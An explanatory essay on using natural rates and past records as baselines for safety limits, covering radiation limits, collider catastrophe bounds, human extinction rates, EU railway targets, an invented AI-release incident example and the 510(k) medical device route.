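Everyone receives radiation from rocks, food, cosmic rays and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. The worldwide average is about 2.4 millisieverts (mSv) a year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, recommends that regulated sources add no more than 1 mSv a year for members of the public, not counting medical treatment.

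In 1990 the ICRP defended its limit of 1 mSv a year partly by pointing to variation in natural radiation. People receive about 1 mSv a year from natural sources other than radon, and at least twice as much in some places. Few people would consider living in those places unacceptable, so the commission could argue that an extra 1 mSv was tolerable too.

However, the 1 mSv limit may allow more risk than MEM does. Radiation experts commonly estimate that each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. If this holds at low doses, a year at the limit adds a risk of 5 in 100,000, which is five times what MEM allows. The ICRP does want doses kept as far below the limit as is reasonably achievable.

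When the limits are written as r_new ≤ k·b + m, with m = 0, the multiplier k is about 0.4 for the ICRP's limit, 0.05 for MEM and 0.001 for the NRC's goals. Regulators also had to decide how much extra risk was tolerable, so the natural rates alone don't explain why the multipliers differ by a factor of 400. A limit can look well founded because its baseline is a natural rate, even when its multiplier is a judgement.

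Natural rates can also hide harm. In 1996, the Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation protection specialists, advised against estimating risks numerically for doses below 5 rem in one year or 10 rem in a lifetime (50 and 100 mSv) above natural background. It reasoned that nobody can detect health effects at such doses. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that an undetectable effect may still be large. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he imagines two chemicals that each give cancer to 5 in 1,000 people exposed. One causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify every victim. The other raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

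Hansson writes that, as a rule of thumb, studies of human populations reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more in a disease's rate. For a disease that kills one person in ten, an extra lifetime risk of 1 in 100 could therefore go unnoticed. At the estimated 5 percentage points per sievert, 10 rem (0.1 sievert) would add half a percentage point to the risk of fatal cancer, the same as Hansson's second chemical. The Health Physics Society would reply that this estimate may not hold at low doses and that the most likely effect is none. The difficulty of detecting an effect among the natural cases doesn't support either position.

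### What cosmic rays can prove about colliders

A catastrophe that has never happened has no death rate, so a safety limit can't be set as a fraction of one. Physicists have instead asked whether the conditions in a potentially dangerous experiment have already occurred in nature. This question became prominent in 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of how courts might handle such fears, the physicist Frank Wilczek had called one disaster scenario "not plausible", but questions about the collider's safety still spread through the media.

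That scenario involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks, particles not found in ordinary atoms. If a collision produced a stable, negatively charged strangelet, it might absorb nearby nuclei, grow, and eventually convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Another fear was that empty space might be unstable, and that a violent collision could shift it into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

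The argument that the collider is safe uses cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly collide with other matter. If n similar natural collisions have caused no disaster, the chance that the collider's N collisions will cause one is at most roughly N/n. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, expected about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions over the collider's ten years. An earlier study had estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions had occurred where we would have noticed if one had made empty space collapse. The chance that the collider causes such a collapse is therefore at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

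The argument is weaker for strangelets. About 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on the Moon's surface without destroying it. But RHIC collides gold nuclei, which are much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and most of the iron collisions had less energy than RHIC's. A cosmic ray also hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so any strangelet it produced would fly off at high speed and might break up in the lunar rock, whereas RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet nearly at rest. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that under sufficiently unlikely assumptions the Moon's survival gives no useful limit. They rely mainly on theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets cannot form.

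The same question arose in 2008 for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) estimates that the LHC would produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in ten years of operation. Cosmic rays of at least the same energy have caused about 6 × 10²² collisions on Earth over four billion years, and 7 × 10²⁶ on the Sun. The cosmic-ray figures assume that every ray is a single proton. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) notes that if the rays were all heavier nuclei, its own estimate would shrink by a factor of roughly the nucleus's mass number, which is 56 for iron.

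A tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray might also move so fast that it passes straight through the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore examined white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such black holes yet have survived.

### How small a chance of catastrophe is small enough?

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) argued that the cosmic-ray bounds on the risk from RHIC were not reassuring without the theoretical arguments, although some of his colleagues had said they were. He accepted that the real risk was probably zero.

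Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz had derived a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a quick destruction of the Earth over RHIC's ten years. They used the rate of exploding stars, since a strangelet that fell into a star would convert it in an event resembling a supernova. Kent multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

The most pessimistic bound on the risk of catastrophe in the revised version of Jaffe and colleagues' review, 10⁻⁵, implies 60,000 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent doubted that any government would authorise a collider that was certain to kill exactly 120 people. If people are risk-averse, they should regard a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as a certain loss of the expected number of lives, so a risk equivalent to 120 expected deaths should be unacceptable too.

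Kent also found mistakes in how the physicists had interpreted their results. Dar and his co-authors wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but that is 50 million ten-year runs, and at a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per run the expected number of catastrophes is one. The first version of Jaffe and colleagues' review described bounds as high as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed the phrase and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable.

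Jaffe and colleagues' bounds were also weaker than they looked, because they were based on a strangelet rate at which the Moon would have been hit by one dangerous strangelet on average during its lifetime. Kent points out that the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving at that rate. To get 95% confidence, one would have to multiply the bounds by three.

To find a stricter limit, Kent turned to Britain's policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing risks until they fell below one in a million a year, for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five deaths as typical, Kent scaled this up to the world's population:

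10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

He calculates that the limit should be about ten million times stricter, or 10⁻²² a year, if future generations count as much as people alive now and Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years.

De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He may have meant that the true risk could be far below the bound, so the 120 deaths may correspond to no real danger. Kent agrees that a bound is not an estimate, but he thinks it is reassuring on its own only if people would go ahead knowing that the true risk equalled it. That seems right when the bound is the only evidence, but Jaffe and colleagues could still defend the collider on theoretical grounds, which Kent deliberately left aside.

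Kent's figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is more open to challenge. It is justified only if the waste policy was right and a collider is no more beneficial than a waste site, and Kent concedes that some forms of cost-benefit analysis might show it to be too strict. It would also be extremely hard to show that an experiment meets this limit. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls even a one-in-a-million probability of error alarmingly high when a global catastrophe is at stake, but few arguments in physics are secure enough to have a lower chance of a hidden mistake, let alone one below 10⁻¹⁵. Kent replies that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have made the bounds much tighter, and that scientists should agree on an acceptable limit before they need one.

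Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European laboratory that runs the LHC, considered a looser limit called the asteroid test. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity, so the natural risk of extinction from asteroids is roughly 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. The test accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year. This limit is a million times looser than Kent's, but Dar and his co-authors' bound, which works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, would still narrowly fail it. Kent rejected the test because he thought an unavoidable natural risk doesn't justify imposing an avoidable one. He added that astronomers may be able to prevent asteroid impacts, in which case even the natural risk is avoidable.

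### The natural rate of human extinction

Asteroids are only one natural danger, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided having to list them all by using the time that humanity has already survived. If the annual extinction rate μ is constant, the probability of surviving for t years is:

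P(survival) = e^(−μt)

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" derives limits on the annual risk of natural extinction from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the paper considers a higher natural risk almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, and the paper concludes with modest confidence that the true risk is lower. If the whole genus *Homo*, about two million years old, is the right group to count, the modest-confidence limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

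A species that had died out early could not have made this calculation. The LHC comparison has the same problem, because nobody would be here to count cosmic rays if one had destroyed the Earth. Our long survival may therefore show only that observers need a long history to exist, even if the risk during that history was high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of science.

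In the simplest model, the ability to do science arises by chance at a constant rate, and correcting for the bias at most doubles the limits. If extinction were very likely, the few species that developed science would usually have done so early. For example, if species lasted 1,000 years on average, a typical species that developed science would have a history of about 1,000 years, rather than humans' 200,000.

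The method fails if a species always needs a fixed time, such as 195,000 years, to develop science, because every species with scientists would then have a long history whatever its extinction rate. The paper calls this implausible. Signs of modern behaviour, such as art and advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing seems to have varied a good deal.

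Other evidence fits their limits. Mammal species have typically died out at rates of at most about two per million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. One recent estimate puts very large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, which seems to exceed the limits, but people in South Africa thrived both before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

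The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. They can't cover nuclear weapons, which earlier humans didn't face, or the possible dangers the paper mentions from future biotechnology and artificial general intelligence. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, even the lower figure would make the extinction risk that year more than four times the paper's most conservative limit.

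Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated their figures to compare natural with man-made dangers, not to set safety limits. The figures would make poor limits. A risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, applied to eight billion people, means about 92,000 expected deaths a year. Because the figures are upper bounds, a regulator who used them as a baseline would also permit more risk when less was known. For example, counting from the origin of *Homo sapiens* rather than the genus *Homo* would make the limit ten times looser, even though the danger from asteroids and volcanoes would be the same.

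### Does "natural" mean acceptable?

*Fallacies of risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists ten common mistakes in public debates about risk, two of which apply directly to natural baselines. The fallacy of naturalness is to infer that people should accept something because it is natural. Smallpox was natural, but people still eradicated it. The sheer size fallacy is to argue that because people accept one risk, they should accept any smaller one. For example, a chemical company might argue that people should accept its product because it is less dangerous than lightning.

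Hansson answers that a comparison can guide a decision only if it is between alternatives in that decision. Lightning is not an alternative to a pesticide, so the pesticide should be compared with other pesticides, or with ways of farming without any. Like Fischhoff and colleagues, he holds that people accept whole options rather than the risks in them. On this view, GAMAB makes a useful comparison because a city can choose between its old trams and new ones. Comparing a railway with childhood leukaemia is not useful in this way, since no city can choose between them.

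A new risk also adds to the natural one. When a railway at the MEM limit opens, the children who ride it face the risk from trains on top of the diseases they already faced. Dividing by 20 keeps each added risk small, but it allows for 19 others of the same size, so someone has to check that the total stays tolerable.

Natural rates also change. In several rich European countries, fewer than 1 in 10,000 children between 5 and 15 now die each year, less than half the rate MEM is based on. If engineers updated the figure, the limit for a new railway would fall from 10⁻⁵ to less than 5 × 10⁻⁶, so railways would have to become twice as safe because of improvements in treating childhood cancer. Engineers have kept the old figure, which makes MEM in effect an absolute threshold whose connection with natural death rates is now mostly historical.

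These objections don't show that risks above a natural rate are always wrong. Curry (2013), a climate scientist who reprinted parts of Hansson's article on her blog, says each fallacy has a converse. Surgeons often impose risks far above the natural daily risk of death, and their patients accept them because the alternative is worse.

The best defence of natural baselines is that a small fraction of an unavoidable risk hardly changes anyone's life expectancy. For a 40-year-old who can expect to live another 40 years, a year of riding a railway at the MEM limit shortens her life by an average of 10⁻⁵ × 40 years, or about three and a half hours. She could reasonably accept that for a faster journey to work, and she would gain more from having her blood pressure checked than from worrying about the train. This argument requires only that the added harm to each person is small. Unlike Hansson's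 lightning example, it doesn't depend on anyone having accepted the natural risk.

This gives passengers good reason not to worry, but it is a weaker argument against making a railway safer. If ten million people ride a railway whose risk is at the limit, 100 of them die each year. Kent imagines an industry that kills 10,000 people a year and argues in its defense that these deaths go unnoticed among the natural ones. He expects it would get little sympathy. Like GAMAB, MEM gives a railway no reason to prevent deaths that it could avoid cheaply, so the Swiss engineers apply ALARP below the limit.

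### Where MEM and GAMAB disagree

MEM and GAMAB can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same railway is safe enough. In this invented example, two cities each want to replace an old line with a new one that 200,000 people will ride regularly.

| | Old line | New line | MEM (limit 10⁻⁵) | GAMAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A, risk of death per rider per year | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Pass | Fail |
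| City B, risk of death per rider per year | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Fail | Pass |

In City A, the new line has half the risk that MEM allows, but expected deaths rise from 0.6 to 1 a year. MEM permits this loss of safety for riders because its limit does not depend on how safe their previous service was. In City B, the new line cuts expected deaths from 8 to 4 a year but still has twice the risk that MEM allows.

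City B shows the danger of applying MEM without considering what happens after a refusal. If the city keeps the old line running while engineers redesign the new one, four more people die each year than if it had opened the new line at once. If it closes the old line, the number of deaths depends on how people travel instead, and many may drive. Approving the new line under GAMAB avoids these deaths, but it could leave City B with a dangerous railway for decades, because trains and tunnels last that long.

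A regulator could require new lines to pass both tests. City A would then have to match its old line at 3 × 10⁻⁶, and City B would have to cut its risk to a quarter of the old level. The regulator might approve City B's new line temporarily, on condition that it reaches 10⁻⁵ by a fixed date. A city that has never had a railway and has no comparable one to copy can't use GAMAB, but its engineers can still design to the MEM limit.

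## What happens when the worst past record sets the limit?

A worst-record rule accepts anything no worse than the worst past result. The European Union sets its railway safety targets this way, and Britain's limit on workers' risk of death comes from the most dangerous ordinary jobs. Actual risks are now far below both limits, but stricter rules also apply in both cases. Without such rules, a single bad year or product can set the standard for everything that follows.

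### How the EU sets its rail targets

The opening of the EU's national rail markets to competition raised concerns that inexperienced operators would make the railways less safe. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009) therefore set out how to check that safety does not decline in any member state. It gives each country a national reference value for each of six kinds of risk: to passengers, to staff, to people at level crossings, to trespassers, to "others" (such as bystanders on a platform), and to society as a whole, which combines the rest.

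The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) calculates these values from each country's own accidents. For each year, it adds up the deaths, counting ten serious injuries as one death, and usually divides by the distance that trains ran. It then averages the years, giving less weight to unusual ones. The weight of year i is:

w_i = 1 / |x_i − x̄|

Here x_i is the year's rate and x̄ is the plain average of all the years. If the two differ by less than 1% of x̄, ERA uses 1% of x̄ instead of the difference to avoid dividing by zero.

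Suppose a country's rates over six years are 4, 5, 5, 4, 7 and 11. The plain average is 6. The rate of 11 differs from that average by 5, so that year counts only a fifth as much as a year with a rate of 5 or 7, which differs by 1. The weighted average is about 5.5. One very bad year therefore does little to raise a country's reference value.

The EU-wide target for each kind of risk is the lower of two numbers:

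- the highest national value among the member states
- ten times the EU average

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 April 2012* (2012) lists the values based on data from 2004 to 2009. For society as a whole, Lithuania had the highest rate, at 2,590 deaths per billion train-kilometres, so that is the EU target. Ireland had the lowest, at 114. Hungary's record set the target for passengers, Greece's set the targets for staff and level crossings, and Slovenia's set the target for "others".

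The cap of ten times the average has had no effect. ERA's *Ex-post evaluation CSM CST* (2022), a review of the whole method, found no country above the cap in any risk category. A cap of five times the average would have affected one to five countries, depending on the category.

### Why each country's own record still binds it

If only the EU target applied, Ireland could let its railways become more than 20 times as dangerous. The 2009 decision prevents this by making a country's own reference value its limit unless the EU target is lower. In r_new ≤ k·b + m, the baseline b is the country's average for 2004–2009, k is 1.2 because the decision allows a 20% tolerance, and m is 0.

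ERA's *Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2023) reports that from 2017 to 2021, the rate for railway staff averaged 19.8 deaths per billion train-kilometres in Slovakia and 22.1 in Greece, both far below the EU target of 77.9. Slovakia still failed because its own reference value was 2.7, while Greece passed because its own value was 77.9, which had set the EU target. The method therefore holds countries with good records to a much stricter standard than countries with bad ones.

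Slovakia's failure also rests on small numbers. Its trains run about 50 million kilometres a year, so one worker's death a year produces a rate of 20. ERA acknowledges that the method is more likely to flag countries with few casualties.

The decision gives countries several ways to pass. ERA passes a country if either its latest year or its five-year average is within its reference value. Sweden's average for staff was more than three times its reference value, but Sweden passed because its rate for 2021 was zero. If a country fails this check and is also outside the 20% tolerance, ERA applies two more tests: whether this is the first time in three years, and whether accidents per train-kilometre have risen by no more than chance would explain. A country that fails one of these tests has a "possible deterioration" and must explain it to the Commission. If it fails both, the deterioration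 is "probable", and the country must also submit a plan for improvement where appropriate.

Before ERA fails a country, it also has to check the country's worst recent accident. If that accident was more severe than any in the reference period, ERA leaves it out and recalculates the average.

This exclusion could matter for Greece. The 2023 assessment used data up to 2021 and found passenger risk acceptable in every country. On 28 February 2023, shortly before ERA published the assessment, two trains collided at Tempi in central Greece. Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025) attributes 49 passenger deaths to the crash. If the crash pushes Greece over its limit, ERA must remove it from the average unless Greece had an equally severe accident in 2004–2009. The statistical reason for this is that one crash is weak evidence that a whole railway has become more dangerous. But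 the exclusion also means that the targets mostly limit ordinary accidents rather than catastrophes.

### Did the railways stay dangerous?

The 2023 assessment found possible deterioration in four countries and probable deterioration in none. Czechia, Germany, Portugal and Slovakia failed for "others", and Slovakia also failed for staff. Some of these failures may be statistical artefacts, because countries under-reported casualties among "others" in the early years, which made their reference values too low, and ERA now uses a different data source that classifies accidents differently.

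In all 26 countries that ERA assessed, the overall accident rate was lower in 2017–2021 than in 2004–2009. Lithuania, whose record had set the EU target, saw its rate fall from 2,588 to 606 deaths per billion train-kilometres. Greece had the highest rate in 2017–2021, at 1,148, which is less than half the target. Eurostat counts 750 deaths in railway accidents in 2024, 40% fewer than in 2010, although deaths rose from 683 in 2021 to 841 in 2023 as traffic recovered from the pandemic. ERA (2026) reports that nearly 30 railway workers still die each year.

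The targets probably contributed little to the improvement in safety. ERA's evaluation found that countries rarely took action because of a bad result. In its interviews, only one country explicitly said that a bad result had led to more money for safety. Countries should have sent the Commission 31 explanatory reports between 2014 and 2019, but ERA could find only 17, and 10 of those concluded that safety had not deteriorated.

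The targets also failed in their secondary aim of narrowing the safety gap between countries. A country with a poor record had no incentive to catch up, because the EU target was no stricter than the worst record. In 2014 and 2015, ERA ran a programme for countries with relatively low safety levels, but by 2020 it had no evidence that they had improved more than the others.

European railways therefore show that a lax limit does not always keep risk high. But governments and railway companies had other reasons to prevent accidents, including other EU safety rules, so the railways are much weaker evidence of what happens when those reasons are missing.

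As safety improved, the national limits became lax too. Lithuania could have become five times as dangerous as it was in 2017–2021 and remained within the 20% tolerance. ERA tested how newer reference values would change the results for 2018. The values from 2004–2009 produced 11 failures at the tolerance stage, while values from 2013–2017 produced 31, and only three failures appeared in both sets. Some of the 31 would have been due to chance, since lower reference values are easier to exceed by chance and later checks exist to remove such cases. But with the old values, ERA could not detect a country that had improved greatly and then started to become less safe.

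ERA has recommended replacing the old reference values, but its *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2025) still used them. A note published with the 2026 report of the same title lists outdated reference values among the method's known weaknesses.

### Britain's limit for workers

HSE also based its limit for workers, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, on bad records, but it used the records of whole occupations, such as mining, rather than countries.

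Over a 40-year career, a worker at this limit has about a 4% chance of dying in an accident at work:

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039

A company with 5,000 such workers would lose five of them a year.

A limit this loose could do harm if employers treated it as the standard for an acceptable workplace. British law prevents that by requiring them to reduce risks below the limit under ALARP, so a farmer can't defend a dangerous machine by pointing out that miners once faced greater dangers.

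HSE's limit is also a fixed number, so a disaster doesn't loosen it. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The British offshore workforce numbered only tens of thousands, so its risk of death that year was well above 1 in 1,000. If HSE had set its limit at the worst year in any industry, Piper Alpha would have made the limit several times looser.

### Why the limit can only rise

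If a regulator keeps adding new results to the record, the limit L after each new result x is:

L_new = max(L_old, x)

A good year leaves the limit unchanged, and a year worse than any before it raises the limit. No result can lower it.

The EU came close to raising its targets in this way in 2013, when the Commission revised the national reference values. Bulgaria's revised value for "others" was 35.5 deaths per billion train-kilometres, compared with an EU target of 14.5. Recalculating the target with the same formula would have more than doubled it for every country because of Bulgaria's figures.

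The Commission did not change the EU target, so under the 2009 decision that target should have become Bulgaria's limit, subject to a separate assessment and possibly a timetable. But in its 2023 tables, ERA compared Bulgaria's average rate of 33.5 with the country's own value of 35.5 and recorded a pass. At Bulgaria's level of traffic, a rate of 33.5 is only about one death a year, so it is weak evidence that the railway is dangerous, but it is more than twice the EU target.

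Even if nobody revises the figures and no disaster happens, a longer record tends to contain a worse year, because it contains more bad luck. Suppose a railway has an average of 5 serious accidents a year, and that they happen independently of each other. The chance of exactly n accidents in a year is then given by the Poisson distribution:

P(n) = e^(−5) × 5ⁿ / n!

The chance of having 8 or fewer accidents in a year is 93.2%. The chance of this happening in every one of ten years is 0.932¹⁰, or about 49%, so the worst year is slightly more likely than not to have at least 9. The median number of accidents in the worst year is 9 for a 10-year record, 10 for a 30-year record and 11 for a 100-year record, even though the railway's safety has not changed.

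A second railway is twice as dangerous, averaging 10 accidents a year. It passes a limit of 9 in 46% of years. The table compares this limit with others that a regulator might take from the first railway's record.

| Limit | Accidents allowed | Chance that the unchanged railway fails | Chance that the railway with twice the risk passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 years (median) | 2 | 88% | 0.3% |
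| Long-run average | 5 | 38% | 7% |
| Worst of 10 years (median) | 9 | 3% | 46% |
| Worst of 100 years (median) | 11 | 0.5% | 70% |

The worst of ten years has some merit as a limit. An unchanged railway would rarely exceed it through bad luck, whereas it would exceed a limit set at the average in more than a third of years. The railway with twice the risk would also have only about a 10% chance of passing three years in a row. But the rule gets weaker as the record gets longer, even though a longer record gives the regulator better information about the true risk.

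A regulator could use that information by pooling several years. Over five years, the first railway averages 25 accidents and the second averages 50. With a limit of 35, the regulator would wrongly fail the first railway about 2% of the time and wrongly pass the second about as often. If the regulator has to judge single years, it could set the limit at the 90th percentile of past years instead of the maximum. For the first railway this is 8 accidents, and it stays close to 8 as the record grows.

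The rule is weakest if years that exceed the limit also enter the record. Suppose the second railway replaces the first, exceeds the limit, and keeps running while the regulator adds its results to the record. After ten years, its worst year would typically have 15 accidents. The limit would then be three times the original average, and the second railway would pass in 95% of years.

### One bad AI release

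In this invented example, an AI company has released five models. In order of release, they caused 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 serious incidents per million agent tasks. The company now wants to release a sixth model, which has a rate of 11.

Chance is a poor explanation for the fifth model's 12 incidents. If its true rate had been 2 per million tasks, only about one in 700,000 runs of a million tasks would have produced 12 or more incidents. Either the model was much worse than its predecessors, or people used it in more dangerous ways. Under a worst-record rule, the company can still release the sixth model, even though its rate is more than five times the median.

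| Baseline | Limit | A model at 11 | A model at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best record | 1 | Fail | Fail |
| Median | 2 | Fail | Fail |
| Average | 4 | Fail | Pass |
| Average of the last three releases | 5.7 | Fail | Pass |
| Worst of the last three releases | 12 | Pass | Pass |
| Worst record | 12 | Pass | Pass |

The median is the hardest to distort. It would still be 2 if the fifth model had caused 120 incidents, whereas the average would have risen to 25.6. But a strict median rule would reject a model that caused 3 incidents, even though that model may be no worse than the typical release. A model with a true rate of 2 incidents per million tasks has a 32% chance of causing 3 or more in a million tasks. A regulator who used the median would therefore need to allow a margin or require more testing.

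The best record is partly due to good luck, just as the worst is partly due to bad luck. A model with a true rate of 3 serious incidents per million tasks has a 5% chance of completing a million tasks without one. Once a model has done so, every later model must also have none to match it. The company could make this easier by testing each model on fewer tasks, but the results would be less reliable.

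A rolling window lets old failures drop out of the record. If the company counts only the last three releases and the next three have rates of 4, 3 and 4, the worst-record limit falls from 12 to 4. But the 12 stays in the window until all three models have been released. If the company releases a model at 11 before then, the limit falls only to 11 when the 12 drops out. A limit set at the rolling average, 5.7, would have ruled out the model at 11.

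Rolling averages can still miss a slow decline in safety. ERA suggests comparing each country's latest five years with the six years before them. If a country's risk grows by 3% a year, each five-year average will be about 18% higher than the preceding six-year average, within the 20% tolerance. The country could pass every year while its risk doubled in about 24 years. A fixed reference value would detect this within a decade, but it would miss a country that improved greatly and then got worse. A regulator could cover both cases by using the fixed value or the rolling average, whichever is lower.

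### When does one bad record lock in a high risk?

The model at 11 passes only because the company counts a failed product as a precedent. GAMAB excludes such precedents by requiring a reference system with a good service record, and the EU's method for railway changes includes a check on whether the old system would still qualify for approval. If the company excluded any model that it had withdrawn or that a regulator had found unacceptable, the fifth model would no longer count and the worst-record limit would fall from 12 to 3.

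The exclusion would also have to cover failures that nobody acted on. A company that wants a loose limit has a reason not to withdraw a bad model, since withdrawing it would tighten the limit for the next one. An outside body should therefore decide which products count as precedents.

A very loose limit does little harm if something else keeps risk down. European countries had to meet their own reference values as well as the EU target, and British employers have to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Customers can also keep risk down if they can tell which products are dangerous and buy others instead. But a company that saves money or time by releasing a riskier model has a reason to take as much risk as the worst record allows, if no other rule or commercial pressure stops it.

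The danger grows when the record covers a whole industry. If each company may match the worst model any competitor has released, one reckless company can loosen the limit for all of them. Adding companies to the record can raise the limit but never lower it, even if most of the newcomers are careful.

### What can be said for the rule

A worst-record limit is easy to agree on because everyone already meets it. The 2009 decision requires a cost-benefit assessment only for countries whose reference value is above the EU target. Because the formula set the target at the highest national value, no country needed an assessment. A stricter target would have forced some governments to spend money on their railways or argue for an exemption, and they might have refused to accept any target.

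The rule also forbids anything worse than what has already happened, which is useful where no other limit exists. ERA found that its method, including the national reference values, is the only source of numerical rail safety targets in most member states. The method costs well under €100,000 a year, not counting the collection of accident data. ERA values preventing one death at €3.3 million, so even at €100,000 a year the method would pay for itself by preventing one death every 33 years.

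These arguments support using the worst past record as an outer limit, with a duty to improve below it. Products above the limit are so dangerous that a regulator can reject them without weighing costs and benefits. It is acceptable for almost everyone to pass, because those who pass still have a duty to improve. In the AI example, the company could not release a model at 13. It could release the model at 11 only if it showed that it could not reasonably bring the rate closer to 2, the median of its earlier models.

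ERA makes a related proposal for the railways. It would keep the national reference values as mandatory targets, which countries must meet, and make the EU-wide targets aspirational, so that countries should work towards them. The EU would then have to stop basing its EU-wide targets on the worst national record, since every country except the worst has already done better.

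## Does safety decline when each product is compared with the one before?

Safety can decline steadily when each product has to be only nearly as safe as its predecessor, because small permitted losses add up even if every product passes its test. How far it declines depends on how often new products are worse and how well regulators can tell. The history of American medical devices raises serious concerns, while simulations of drug trials suggest that strict testing usually prevents the problem. Regulators can also stop the decline by keeping the original comparator or copying the best performers, but these remedies are expensive and can discourage improvement.

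### How small losses add up

Suppose a regulator lets each new product be up to 5% more dangerous than the one it replaces. If every manufacturer uses the whole allowance, the risk after n replacements is:

r_n = b × 1.05ⁿ

If the original product has risk b and each replacement is 5% riskier than the one before, the twelfth replacement is about 80% riskier than the original (1.05¹²b ≈ 1.80b). If the original were an infusion pump that gave 4 wrong doses per million hours, the twelfth replacement would give about 7.2. The limit rises even though each product looks ordinary, whereas under a worst-record rule it rises only after an unusually bad result.

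| Permitted loss per step | Extra risk after 7 steps | Extra risk after 12 steps | Steps until the risk doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% | about 70 |
| 2% | 15% | 27% | about 35 |
| 5% | 41% | 80% | about 14 |
| 10% | 95% | 214% | about 7 |

Twelve steps would take 360 years in a city that buys new trams every 30 years, but only one year at a company that updates its software every month.

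The table shows what the rule allows, and actual results may be very different. If each new pump is on average 2% safer than the last, the risk falls by about 22% over twelve steps under the same rule. Safety declines only if something pushes manufacturers to use up the allowance, such as a cheaper valve that is slightly less accurate.

A rule of "no worse than before" (k = 1 and m = 0) rules out any decline only if the regulator can detect small declines in safety. Suppose testers run a new pump for 10 million hours. At the old rate they would expect 40 wrong doses, and at a rate 5% higher they would expect 42. Chance alone often moves the count by 6 or more. If the regulator rejects a pump only when a count that high would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the old rate, a pump with the 5% higher rate will pass about nine times in ten. To catch it four times in five, testers would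 have to record about 2,500 wrong doses, which would take more than 600 million hours.

The regulator could instead make the manufacturer prove that the new pump is no less safe than the previous one. But no trial can prove that a difference is exactly zero, so the manufacturer needs a margin of allowed difference, and a slightly less safe pump can again be approved.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

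Nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device, called the predicate. FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains the test. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market through this route, so long chains can form. Many go back to devices already on sale in May 1976, when the system began.

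*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace one such chain, which led to the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket. The chain went back more than five decades and contained 95 devices, including 52 socket components. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed revision surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all artificial hips combined. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. About 93,000 people had received some type of ASR hip since 2003, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences.

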